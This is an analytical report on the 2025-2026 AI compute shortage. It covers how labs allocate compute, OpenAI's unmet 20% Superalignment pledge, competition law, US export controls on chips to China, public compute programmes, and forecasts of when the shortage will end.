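Senior leaders at OpenAI decide how to split compute between research and products. Business Insider reported in October 2025 that they included Sam Altman and Fidji Simo, who ran the company's applications, and that the chief scientist and the head of research divided the research share. A small team then moved GPUs from projects that were winding down to ones that were starting. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the process as "pain and suffering" because he had to turn down so many good proposals.

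Dividing compute by judgement lets a lab adjust to new priorities faster than Google Brain's system of credits and prices. But a team's share depends partly on how well its leaders argue for it, and work with distant or uncertain benefits is hard to defend when a model launch needs the same compute.

A lab can also free up compute for research by using its existing chips more efficiently. *Anthropic Locks Every Compute Channel While xAI Rents Out Its Castle* describes an internal xAI memo that called the company's 11% GPU utilisation "embarrassingly low" and set a target of 50%. Reaching that target would have been equivalent to having four and a half times as many chips.

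### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI created a Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to make sure that people could control AI much more capable than themselves. The company promised that over the next four years it would devote 20% of the compute it had already secured to this work.

Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune reported that month, citing anonymous people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for GPUs and that its allocation had never come close to 20%. Leike's public complaint is consistent with their account. OpenAI almost certainly didn't keep the promise while the team existed. The four years run until July 2027, so OpenAI could still spend the full amount on alignment, but no longer through the team to which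 it promised the compute.

The wording made the pledge hard to enforce. Fortune's sources said it was never clear whether the team would get equal amounts of compute each year or most of it at the end. "Secured to date" also fixed the amount while OpenAI's total compute kept growing. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023. A fifth of that is about 20,600, which would have been only 1.2% of its compute two years later. The figure could be higher, because "secured" may have included chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received. Even so, the pledge would have taken a smaller share of OpenAI's compute each year.

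Labs may soon report such figures regularly. In September 2026 Anthropic published a snapshot of its compute allocation in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, reports that Anthropic called compute one of the "most verifiable inputs" to AI research. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that labs log every job and publish the split, perhaps every two weeks, and that an outside auditor check it. They admit that it is hard to separate research that makes models more capable from other research. A lab with a quota for safety work could meet part of it by relabelling experiments it already planned to run.

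## Smaller buyers, competition law and government policy

The customers who wait longest for compute are usually those who can't promise to keep paying for it. A start-up with $20 million could rent 1,000 B200s for about three months at Ornn's early-December price, while a large lab can sign a five-year contract. A cloud provider with one block of chips left will often prefer the lab, even if the start-up offers more per hour.

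Start-ups can rent smaller amounts of compute for short periods. AWS sells GPU reservations called Capacity Blocks, which can be as short as a day, and in January 2026 it raised their price by about 15%. A few months earlier it had cut other GPU prices by up to 45%, according to ITPro's *AWS just quietly increased EC2 Capacity Block prices*. By November, some start-ups were trying to rent out servers they didn't need.

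The shortage also affects companies that don't use accelerators, probably because ordinary servers need the same memory, power and buildings. *Azure capacity constraints in Europe* (Kinane, 2026) describes price rises in October for Azure's older machines and, in some regions, for other machines and storage. Kinane expects European customers to face limited capacity for years. Even Microsoft's GitHub needed extra capacity from AWS in June, according to *Microsoft forced to turn to AWS to boost GitHub cloud capacity* (Hale, 2026).

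AWS keeps a reserve for on-demand customers, but some requests still fail. On its help page, AWS advises customers to wait a few minutes, ask for fewer machines or not specify an exact location. Such failures also happened before the shortage, and the large clouds don't publish how often requests fail, so complaints like those InfoQ reported can't show how much worse the problem has become.

### Universities and countries without data centres

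*Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time, and 85% of researchers had no budget for cloud computing. The Chinese lab DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million GPU-hours to train its V3 model, which would take four similar GPUs about 80 years running continuously.

Lack of money explains most of this gap, but the shortage makes it worse. One-year H100 rents rose 38% between October 2025 and March 2026, so a $50,000 grant bought 28% fewer hours.

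Access also varies greatly between universities. From 2014 to 2023, the most research-intensive American universities accounted for about three-quarters of computing time on national academic systems. *An Empirical Analysis of High-Performance Computing Education in Germany* (2026) found computing clusters at 55 of 64 universities but at only eight of 38 universities of applied sciences. *Institutional Research Computing Capabilities in Australia* (2025) found GPUs concentrated at a few institutions.

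It is less clear how much this harms research. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) uses papers on language processing to argue that more compute doesn't guarantee more influence, though it cites earlier work that linked GPU resources to publication and citations. Studies of published papers also miss the experiments that researchers never tried because they lacked chips.

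Oxford University researchers counted only 32 countries with specialised AI data centres in 2025. Companies elsewhere can rent from abroad unless the law requires their data to stay in their own country. They also depend on another government's export rules.

### When refusing to supply breaks the law

Google supplies Anthropic with chips, owns part of the company and competes with it. Google could gain by delaying chip deliveries to Anthropic, and it can learn from the lab's orders how fast the lab plans to grow. Whether withholding chips would be legal depends mostly on the supplier's market power.

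American law usually lets a company choose its customers. The main exception comes from *Aspen Skiing* (1985), in which the Supreme Court ruled against a ski company that had ended a profitable joint ticket with a smaller rival and refused to sell the rival its lift tickets even at full price. In *Trinko* (2004), the court said that case was close to the limit of what the law forbids.

A lab that sued a cloud provider would have to show that the provider had monopoly power and had probably given up profit to hurt it. Both would be hard to prove in 2026. AWS has 28% of the global cloud market (Faisal, 2026, *EU Names AWS and Azure Cloud Gatekeepers*), and American courts rarely find monopoly power below about half of a market. A provider that turns a lab away during a shortage can rent the same chips to someone else, so it may give up no profit.

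EU law is somewhat stricter on dominant companies. Under the *Bronner* judgment of 1998, a dominant company must supply a rival only if the rival can't do without the product and a refusal would eliminate that rival as a competitor. In a 2025 judgment about Google's Android Auto, the EU's highest court dropped the first condition for platforms that their owners had built for other companies to use. A cloud looks like such a platform, but the case was about making an app work with Google's software, and it's uncertain whether courts would apply the ruling to a limited stock of chips.

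The closest precedent for rationing comes from the 1973 oil crisis. The European Commission ruled that BP had abused a dominant position by cutting supplies to one Dutch buyer much more sharply than to others. In 1978 the European Court of Justice overturned the decision because the buyer was only an occasional customer, and BP could put its regular customers first. By the same reasoning, a dominant cloud provider could probably honour long contracts before serving newcomers. It would face much greater legal risk if it cut off an established customer for becoming a rival.

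### What regulators have found

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) studied Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. Its staff reported in January 2025 that the labs had to spend much of the money they received on their investors' clouds, and that some investors had gained rights to be consulted or to limit the labs' dealings with others. The staff warned that these terms could make it harder for labs to switch clouds and for other developers to get compute, but did not conclude that anyone had broken the law. The partnerships have not tied either lab to one supplier, as both have since signed large contracts with several clouds.

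Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decided in 2024 and 2025 that the same three partnerships did not qualify for review as mergers. Its separate cloud inquiry found that AWS and Microsoft together took as much as 70% of British customers' cloud spending and that customers had trouble switching providers, according to National Technology News' *CMA finds Amazon and Microsoft harming competition in UK cloud market*. ITPro's *‘Misses the mark’* reports that both companies rejected the findings. The CMA thought AI was having little effect on cloud competition in 2025 but expected that to change as cloud providers and model developers became more closely linked, according to City AM's *Big tech hits back as CMA flags ‘harmful” cloud dominance*.

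The inquiry recommended considering both companies for special regulation, but in March 2026 the CMA chose not to prioritize cloud infrastructure, according to Macfarlanes' *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions*. It instead accepted non-binding promises about data-transfer fees and compatibility, Tech Policy Press reports, and opened an investigation into Microsoft's business software.

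The European Commission went further on 8 December 2026 by bringing AWS and Azure under the Digital Markets Act, its law for the largest digital platforms. Kirkwood (2026), in *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight*, reports that both have six months to comply with rules on moving data and switching software, and could face fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover. Faisal reports that Amazon plans to appeal and that Microsoft objects to the Commission leaving out Google Cloud.

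These measures would do little for a customer who can't get accelerators. The Act's duty to offer fair access covers app stores, search engines and social networks, but not clouds. Being able to leave AWS easily doesn't help much if Azure has no capacity either. The Commission is still investigating whether the Act suits cloud computing, so the rules could change.

The cloud companies' best defence is that they build more capacity because they can use some of it themselves. In the newsvendor example, the owner earned 1 on each unit sold, lost 3 on each idle one and so built for the 25th percentile of demand. If it could recover 2 of the 3 by using idle units itself, it would build for the 50th. Forcing owners to share capacity could weaken this incentive to build, a concern the Supreme Court also raised in *Trinko*. But the defence is much weaker for chips already installed, and neoclouds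 have built quickly without large AI products of their own.

### Export controls

The United States decides which countries can buy the most advanced American-designed chips, wherever they are made. In January 2026 it began considering sales to China of Nvidia's H200, an H100 with more memory, case by case instead of normally refusing them. AMD's MI325X and less capable chips also qualify. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the seller must certify that:

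- the sale won't delay any order from an American customer for use in the United States
- making the chips won't divert foundry capacity from similar or better chips for American users
- shipments of the product to China won't exceed half of those to American customers.

The think tank IFP estimated that this could allow up to a million chips, which at the 50% limit implies about two million for American customers.

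Another rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and covers chips that Chinese companies use remotely. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if they know it will provide computing equivalent to more than about 760 H100s to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already exceed this limit have 90 days to get a licence or may face future restrictions.

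The November rule also requires licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts qualifying American companies. An American cloud company can therefore open a site in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian company, so these countries may become more dependent on the hyperscalers. The rule also formally scrapped most of the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up a worldwide licensing system.

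### Do sales to China reduce supply elsewhere?

IFP says that when supply is tight, making H200s for China means making fewer Blackwell chips, because both use the same kinds of memory, processor wafers and packaging. *Export Controls*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, says there is no meaningful trade-off between H200s and newer chips such as Vera Rubin, because their supply chains differ. The two compare the H200 with different chips, so both could be right.

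The H200 has one large processor die and 141 gigabytes of HBM. The B300, a Blackwell chip from the same 5nm family, has two dies and 288 gigabytes. The table assumes that a packaging wafer fits 29 H200s or 17 B300s and that suppliers can switch all of their capacity between the two chips.

| Used to make a million H200s | B300s it could have supported |
|---|---|
| 1 million processor dies | 500,000 |
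| 141 million gigabytes of HBM | 490,000 |
| about 34,500 packaging wafers | 590,000 |

Memory is the tightest limit, so a million H200s would displace at most about 490,000 B300s. That is about 3% of the 15.4 million accelerators a year that TSMC's reported packaging capacity implied for the end of 2026. The effect on Rubin would be smaller. It probably wouldn't be zero, because TSMC is converting 5nm equipment to the 3nm work Rubin needs.

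Selling chips already in stock uses no factory capacity, though an American buyer might have wanted them. Chips made for China are harder to reconcile with the certification, because a factory with no spare capacity can hardly make them without delaying other orders. Even so, the Commerce Department approved 879,000 of the more than 3.4 million chips requested between December 2025 and May 2026, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that the official in charge pressed staff to speed up approvals.

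US approval did not guarantee delivery, because China was also restricting imports. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November, according to a Reuters report cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Each does about as much computing as an H100, so together they equal about a third of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025. Nvidia said it had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in its latest quarter but was no longer shipping them. At an assumed $27,000 each, that would be only about 90,000 chips, so Reuters' count may be too high, or Nvidia may have sold the rest earlier or still own them.

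Sales to China therefore reduce supply elsewhere, but probably by only a few percent. In late 2026, leaving finished chips unused in Hong Kong was a clearer waste of compute than making new chips for Chinese customers.

### Public compute programmes

Governments have tried to help researchers and small companies by buying or subsidising compute. The National AI Research Resource pilot, started in 2024, gives American researchers time on government supercomputers and access to computing donated by companies. Britain and Germany have built their own machines, while India subsidises the rental of privately owned GPUs. The table compares some of these programmes with AWS, which installs an accelerator about every 14 seconds.

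| Programme | Accelerators | Time AWS takes to install as many |
|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI, Britain (opened 2025) | 5,448 | 21 hours |
| JUPITER, Germany (opened 2025) | about 24,000 | 4 days |
| IndiaAI Mission (late 2025) | about 38,000 | 6 days |
| Solstice, United States (announced 2025) | 100,000 | 16 days |
| One EU "AI gigafactory" (proposed 2025) | about 100,000 | 16 days |

The comparison is rough because some of AWS's Trainium chips are slower than the Nvidia chips in these machines and because AWS replaces old hardware, but correcting for such differences would not close the gap. The five gigafactories the EU has proposed would together have as many accelerators as AWS installs in less than three months.

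Public supercomputers are too small to rival those of the frontier labs, but they can make a large difference to universities. JUPITER could give 6,000 researchers four GPUs each. But a government that buys chips competes with other buyers for the same supply, so during a shortage its purchases mainly change who gets them.

Researchers may also be unable to use compute they have won. *After the Award* (2026) warns that schemes often count a credit or account as access even if the researcher can't activate it or use it with the necessary data. Of the ten schemes it examined, frontier labs ran six, and only one was a public compute allocation.

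### Does scarcity help oversight?

Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues argued in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that compute is easier to oversee than data or algorithms. Large clusters are hard to hide, suppliers can refuse to sell to particular buyers, and anyone with the records can count the chips. Because a few companies dominate the supply chain, a government can trace most advanced chips by regulating those companies. The November export rule relies on this by requiring suppliers to find out who will use a data centre.

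Counting chips shows how much computing a company could do, but not what computing it is doing. The count becomes a weaker check as algorithms improve, because developers can train a given model with fewer chips. Sastry and colleagues also warned that controls on compute could invade privacy and concentrate power.

A shortage adds to that concentration. Companies that already have compute can keep developing models while newcomers wait. They also decide which outside researchers may use their compute. Researchers who rely on a lab's credits to test its models may hesitate to criticise the lab.

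The case for oversight depends on the small number of chip suppliers rather than on a shortage of chips. If TSMC and Nvidia doubled their output, governments could still trace chips through them, and start-ups and universities could get chips more easily. A shortage may make tracking slightly easier, because suppliers look more closely at each buyer, but it also makes smuggling more profitable. A shortage is therefore a poor substitute for rules on who must report large clusters and what inspectors may check.

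## How chip shortages end

A compute shortage can end because suppliers build enough, because buyers want less, or because lenders and investors stop paying for expansion. If supply catches up, rental prices fall while compute use keeps growing. If demand drops, rental prices fall and chips sit idle. If funding stops, companies order fewer chips and build fewer sites, and the effect on rental prices depends on who was renting. A lab funded by investors would have to give up chips, making them available to other customers. Customers who pay from their own revenue would still want compute, and slower construction could prolong their shortage.

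### The investment cycle

Chip gluts usually start during the preceding shortage. When prices are high, every supplier orders new factories at about the same time. Prices stay high until those factories open, so suppliers order even more. Then the new capacity arrives all at once. Its owners keep producing as long as a chip sells for more than it costs to make, so prices can fall very far.

Suppose buyers want 100 units a year at a normal price of $100, and suppliers can make 100. Demand then jumps to 140 and stays there. Each unit of shortage adds $2 to the price, and each unit of surplus takes $2 off. Every year suppliers order new capacity equal to that year's shortage, and it opens two years later.

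| Year | Demand at $100 | Capacity | New capacity ordered | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 | $100 |
| 1 | 140 | 100 | 40 | $180 |
| 2 | 140 | 100 | 40 | $180 |
| 3 | 140 | 140 | 0 | $100 |
| 4 | 140 | 180 | 0 | $20 |

The mistake happens in year 2, when suppliers order another 40 units although the first 40 are already on the way. Rival companies can easily make this mistake because each knows its own plans much better than the others'. Even without the second order, if demand had slipped back to 120 by year 3, the first would have left 20 units too many and a price of $60.

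Accelerator makers' sales can also fall when their customers keep growing but do so more slowly, because customers buy chips only to expand their fleets or replace worn-out units. Suppose cloud companies have 100 units of compute, a fifth of the fleet wears out each year, and they want to double it in a year. They buy 120 units, 100 to grow and 20 as replacements. The next year they want only 25% more, so they buy 50 to grow and 40 as replacements. Chip sales fall by a quarter, from 120 units to 90, even though the fleet grows from 200 units to 250.

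### Three earlier gluts

Memory prices more than doubled between mid-2016 and 2018, and Samsung roughly doubled its spending on chip factories in 2017. Cloud companies had been buying memory ahead of need, and in late 2018 they paused purchases to use up their stocks. The contract price of a standard 8-gigabit PC memory chip fell 64%, from $8.19 in September 2018 to $2.94 in July 2019. SK Hynix's operating profit fell 87% in a year.

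The same three companies dominate memory today, so having few suppliers doesn't prevent a glut. (TSMC is safer in advanced processors because it has hardly any rivals.) Contracts are the bigger difference. SK Hynix has long-term agreements covering more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028, according to *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* (Ganglani, 2026). Whether these agreements would keep prices up in a glut depends on terms that outsiders haven't seen.

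**The pandemic shortage, 2020 to 2022.** Average waits for chips rose from about 14 weeks at the end of 2020 to about 27 in spring 2022, according to the financial firm Susquehanna. The consultancy AlixPartners estimated that the shortage would cost carmakers $210 billion in sales in 2021. Then demand fell from people who had already bought computers during lockdowns, and PC shipments dropped by about 16% in 2022. Memory makers were soon losing billions of dollars while carmakers were still short of some chips, so the shortage ended at different times for different buyers.

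In that glut, Nvidia's gaming revenue fell by more than half in two quarters, and the company took a charge of about $1.2 billion, partly for supplies it had promised to buy and no longer needed. Because those orders were binding, the loss fell on Nvidia rather than its suppliers. Its purchase commitments are now hundreds of times larger than that charge.

**American fibre-optic networks, around 2000.** Telecom companies borrowed heavily to lay cable across the country, encouraged by a claim from WorldCom's internet business that traffic was doubling every 100 days. In 1998, AT&T researchers Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko found that it was doubling about once a year. Over two years, traffic would grow about 158-fold at the first rate and fourfold at the second. Better lasers also let each fibre carry far more data. Global Crossing went bankrupt in January 2002 and WorldCom in July. By common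 estimates, less than 5% of the fibre was in use.

That last figure exaggerates the waste, because digging the trench was the expensive part, so companies put in many spare strands. The resemblance to AI compute is still worrying, since both involve borrowed money, inflated demand and rapid gains in efficiency. The main difference in AI's favour is that customers have been using nearly all the accelerators that were ready for use, whereas most of the fibre carried no traffic before the crash. But unused fibre kept its value for decades and later carried streaming video, while an accelerator left idle for three years would be nearly worthless. An AI glut would therefore probably be shorter than the fibre glut but leave less of value for the next owner.

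### When forecasters expect the shortage to end

TSMC's forecast below comes from *TSMC CEO C.C. Wei says, ‘It will be a long time’* (Morales, 2026). *SK Hynix says 2027 will be the 'worst year' for memory shortage* (Roach, 2026) reports the 2030 forecast that SK Hynix gave in July, when it listed its shares on Nasdaq. The company repeated that date in October. *Samsung, SK Hynix say memory crunch could drag on for years* (Wang, 2026) covers Samsung. The two research firms' views come from *Sigmaintell* (Chiang, 2026) and *SemiAnalysis创始人深度解析* (李).

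| Forecaster | View in 2026 | What it sells or holds |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC | "a long time" before it can meet demand; no date | wafers and packaging |
| SK Hynix | worst in 2027, lasting until 2030 | memory |
| Samsung | could last for years | memory; also runs a foundry |
| Amazon | AWS short of capacity through 2027 | rents out compute; stakes in Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Microsoft | short at least through 2026 | rents out compute; part-owns OpenAI |
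| Google | hard for new customers to get capacity for 2027 | rents out compute, sells TPUs; part-owns Anthropic |
| IEA | HBM short until at least the end of 2027 | no chips or compute; advises governments |
| Sigmaintell | memory gap much narrower in 2027; possible pullback in 2029 | market research |
| Dylan Patel, SemiAnalysis | chip and finance limits may last into 2028 | research for investors and the industry |

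Every company that profits from the shortage expects it to continue. These companies have an interest in saying so, but they also know their own order books best, so they may be right. Memory makers have a particular reason to predict a long shortage, because worried customers sign long contracts. SK Hynix's plans are a little more cautious than its forecast. It will spend at least 40 trillion won on capacity this year and return 100 trillion to shareholders, though much of the shareholder return comes from a one-off investment gain, and a lack of factory space may be limiting the spending on capacity. By late October its shares were just over 50% below their mid-year peak, so investors evidently had doubts too.

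SK Hynix and Sigmaintell contradict each other about 2027, and construction schedules don't fully support either. Stacy Rasgon, a Bernstein analyst who spoke alongside Patel in October, said new clean rooms (the dust-free halls where chips are made) would start opening in 2027, with more of the capacity following in 2028 and 2029. The memory shortage therefore seems more likely to ease in 2028 or 2029 than in 2027. Wang (2026), in *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand*, reported in July that investors were already worried about such an easing.

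In November, SemiAnalysis cut its forecast of global spending on accelerators from $1.04 trillion to $758 billion for 2028, and from $1.53 trillion to $923 billion for 2030, according to 马 (2026), in *SemiAnalysis重磅报告来袭！美国芯片或会过剩 已看到价格降温迹象*. Its reasons included slower revenue growth at the labs, tighter financing and delays to 5.8 gigawatts of American data centres, according to EconoTimes' *SemiAnalysis Cuts 2030 AI Accelerator Spending Forecast to $923 Billion* (2026).

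Despite the cut, the new forecast still has spending rising every year, from $627 billion in 2027, and most of the reduction comes from cheaper chips, according to 456X Semi-AI (2026), in *SemiAnalysis Slashes AI Accelerator Outlook*. The forecast describes a market in which supply catches up and sellers lose their pricing power. It isn't much of a guide to 2030, though, because SemiAnalysis cut its figure for that year by 40% only 11 days after publishing the previous version.

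### Why earlier forecasts failed

In September 2023 Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said the shortage of AI chip packaging was temporary and should ease in about a year and a half. Analysts put TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity at roughly 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023, and press reports put the figure for the end of 2026 at nearly nine times that. But packaging was still limiting customers in July 2026, because demand had grown even faster.

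Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, had a similar experience.

| Date of forecast | Microsoft expected to be short of capacity until |
|---|---|
| January 2025 | about June 2025 |
| July 2025 | December 2025 |
| October 2025 | at least June 2026 |
| April 2026 | at least the end of 2026 |

Over 15 months, the expected end of the shortage moved back by 18 months. Amy Hood, Microsoft's CFO, knew what the company had ordered and roughly when it would arrive, but she couldn't know how much compute customers would want by then.

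Outside observers had better evidence than this record suggests. By early 2024, waits for H100s had reportedly fallen from as much as 11 months to three or four, and some buyers were reselling theirs. In June David Cahn of the investment firm Sequoia wrote that the shortage had subsided. In October Eugene Cheah, who ran an AI start-up, published *$2 H100s: How the GPU Bubble Burst*. In January 2025 the Chinese lab DeepSeek released a cheap, capable reasoning model, and Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of market value in a day. A month later analysts at TD Cowen reported that Microsoft had cancelled data-centre leases for a couple of hundred megawatts, and suggested that the company might have too much capacity.

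Most of these observations were true. H100s had become easier to get, and they kept getting cheaper for most of 2025. The forecasters were wrong to treat one chip, or one company's leases, as the whole market, and to assume that people would keep using AI in the same way. Reasoning models and coding agents then used up the spare capacity.

The usual warning signs are now less reliable, because falling rents, shorter waits, resale and cancelled leases all appeared in 2024 or early 2025 and the shortage still came back.

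### The signs in late 2026

| Sign | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Falling rents for older chips | mixed: H200 rents fell in mid-November, then recovered slightly |
| Shorter lead times | no clear improvement; packaging tools still took about eight months in October |
| Cancelled leases | Anthropic is giving up about 50,000 H200s; 5.8 GW of American sites are late, which isn't the same as cancelled |
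| Unused committed capacity | reports of about 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong; no figures from the large clouds |
| Resale by tenants | some start-ups offering spare servers; the amount is unknown |

Rents were still high in early December but had slipped from their peaks. On Ornn's index, the hourly rent for a B200 fell 8.8% between 8 and 23 November, to $9.07, according to SpaceX资讯's *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片* (2026). In early December it was $8.92, about 10% below its peak but still well above its September level. The H200 had dropped 16% from its November peak, and the newer B300 had dropped 24% from mid-October. The B300 may have fallen further simply because many more of them were arriving. H100, H200 and B200 prices rose again in the week to 28 November, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

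The new price of the chips Anthropic is handing back matters more than their number. The 50,000 H200s are only about 0.3% of the AI compute running worldwide at the end of 2025, but Parekh reports that SpaceX is offering them for early 2027 at about $5 an hour, 23% below the going rate. In the spring, companies were paying extra to secure chips for later. SpaceX is now giving a discount for later delivery, so it probably expects rental prices to fall, although a block this large would normally cost somewhat less anyway.

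Elon Musk disputes that SpaceX is losing pricing power. According to EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026), he says its average rent is rising and prices are lower only for groups of about 5,000 GPUs or fewer. Both accounts could be right, because small renters had been paying much more than large ones and would benefit first as the shortage eases.

Musk also says that Anthropic wants to rent far more, while an Anthropic executive reportedly told analysts that the arrangement would not last beyond mid-2027. Neither statement is strong evidence by itself, because Musk wants to reassure SpaceX's shareholders and Anthropic wants a good price. The contract terms in 凤凰网's *马斯克再谈SpaceX算力对外租赁，嘲讽对手是“伪超大规模厂商”* (2026) are more useful. Anthropic's bill rises to $3.1 billion a month from December, once SpaceX has delivered everything, compared with $1.25 billion in the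 original deal. Anthropic was therefore expanding overall while it gave up old chips, but from early 2027 it can leave with 90 days' notice.

JPMorgan estimated in June that the industry would ship 23.3 million AI chips in 2027, up from 16.3 million in 2026, so buyers will need to spend a good deal more to keep rents where they are. Early figures for November show growth in spending slowing from 40% to 8%, with paid token use up 79% in a month and average prices down 39%, according to EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026). One month proves little, but spending, rather than token use, pays for chips, so a few more months like it would be a stronger warning than Anthropic's returned H200s that the shortage is ending.

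Credit was also tightening. 李 reports that the unsecured bonds of neoclouds such as CoreWeave were yielding close to 15% in October, and that companies other than the hyperscalers were taking on nearly half of all construction. If a chip lasts five years, raising the cost of capital from 8% to 15% increases its yearly capital cost from about 25 cents to 30 cents per dollar of purchase price. A neocloud that had to pay 15% on all its capital would need nearly a fifth more rent to cover its chips than at 8%, and rents had begun to slip.
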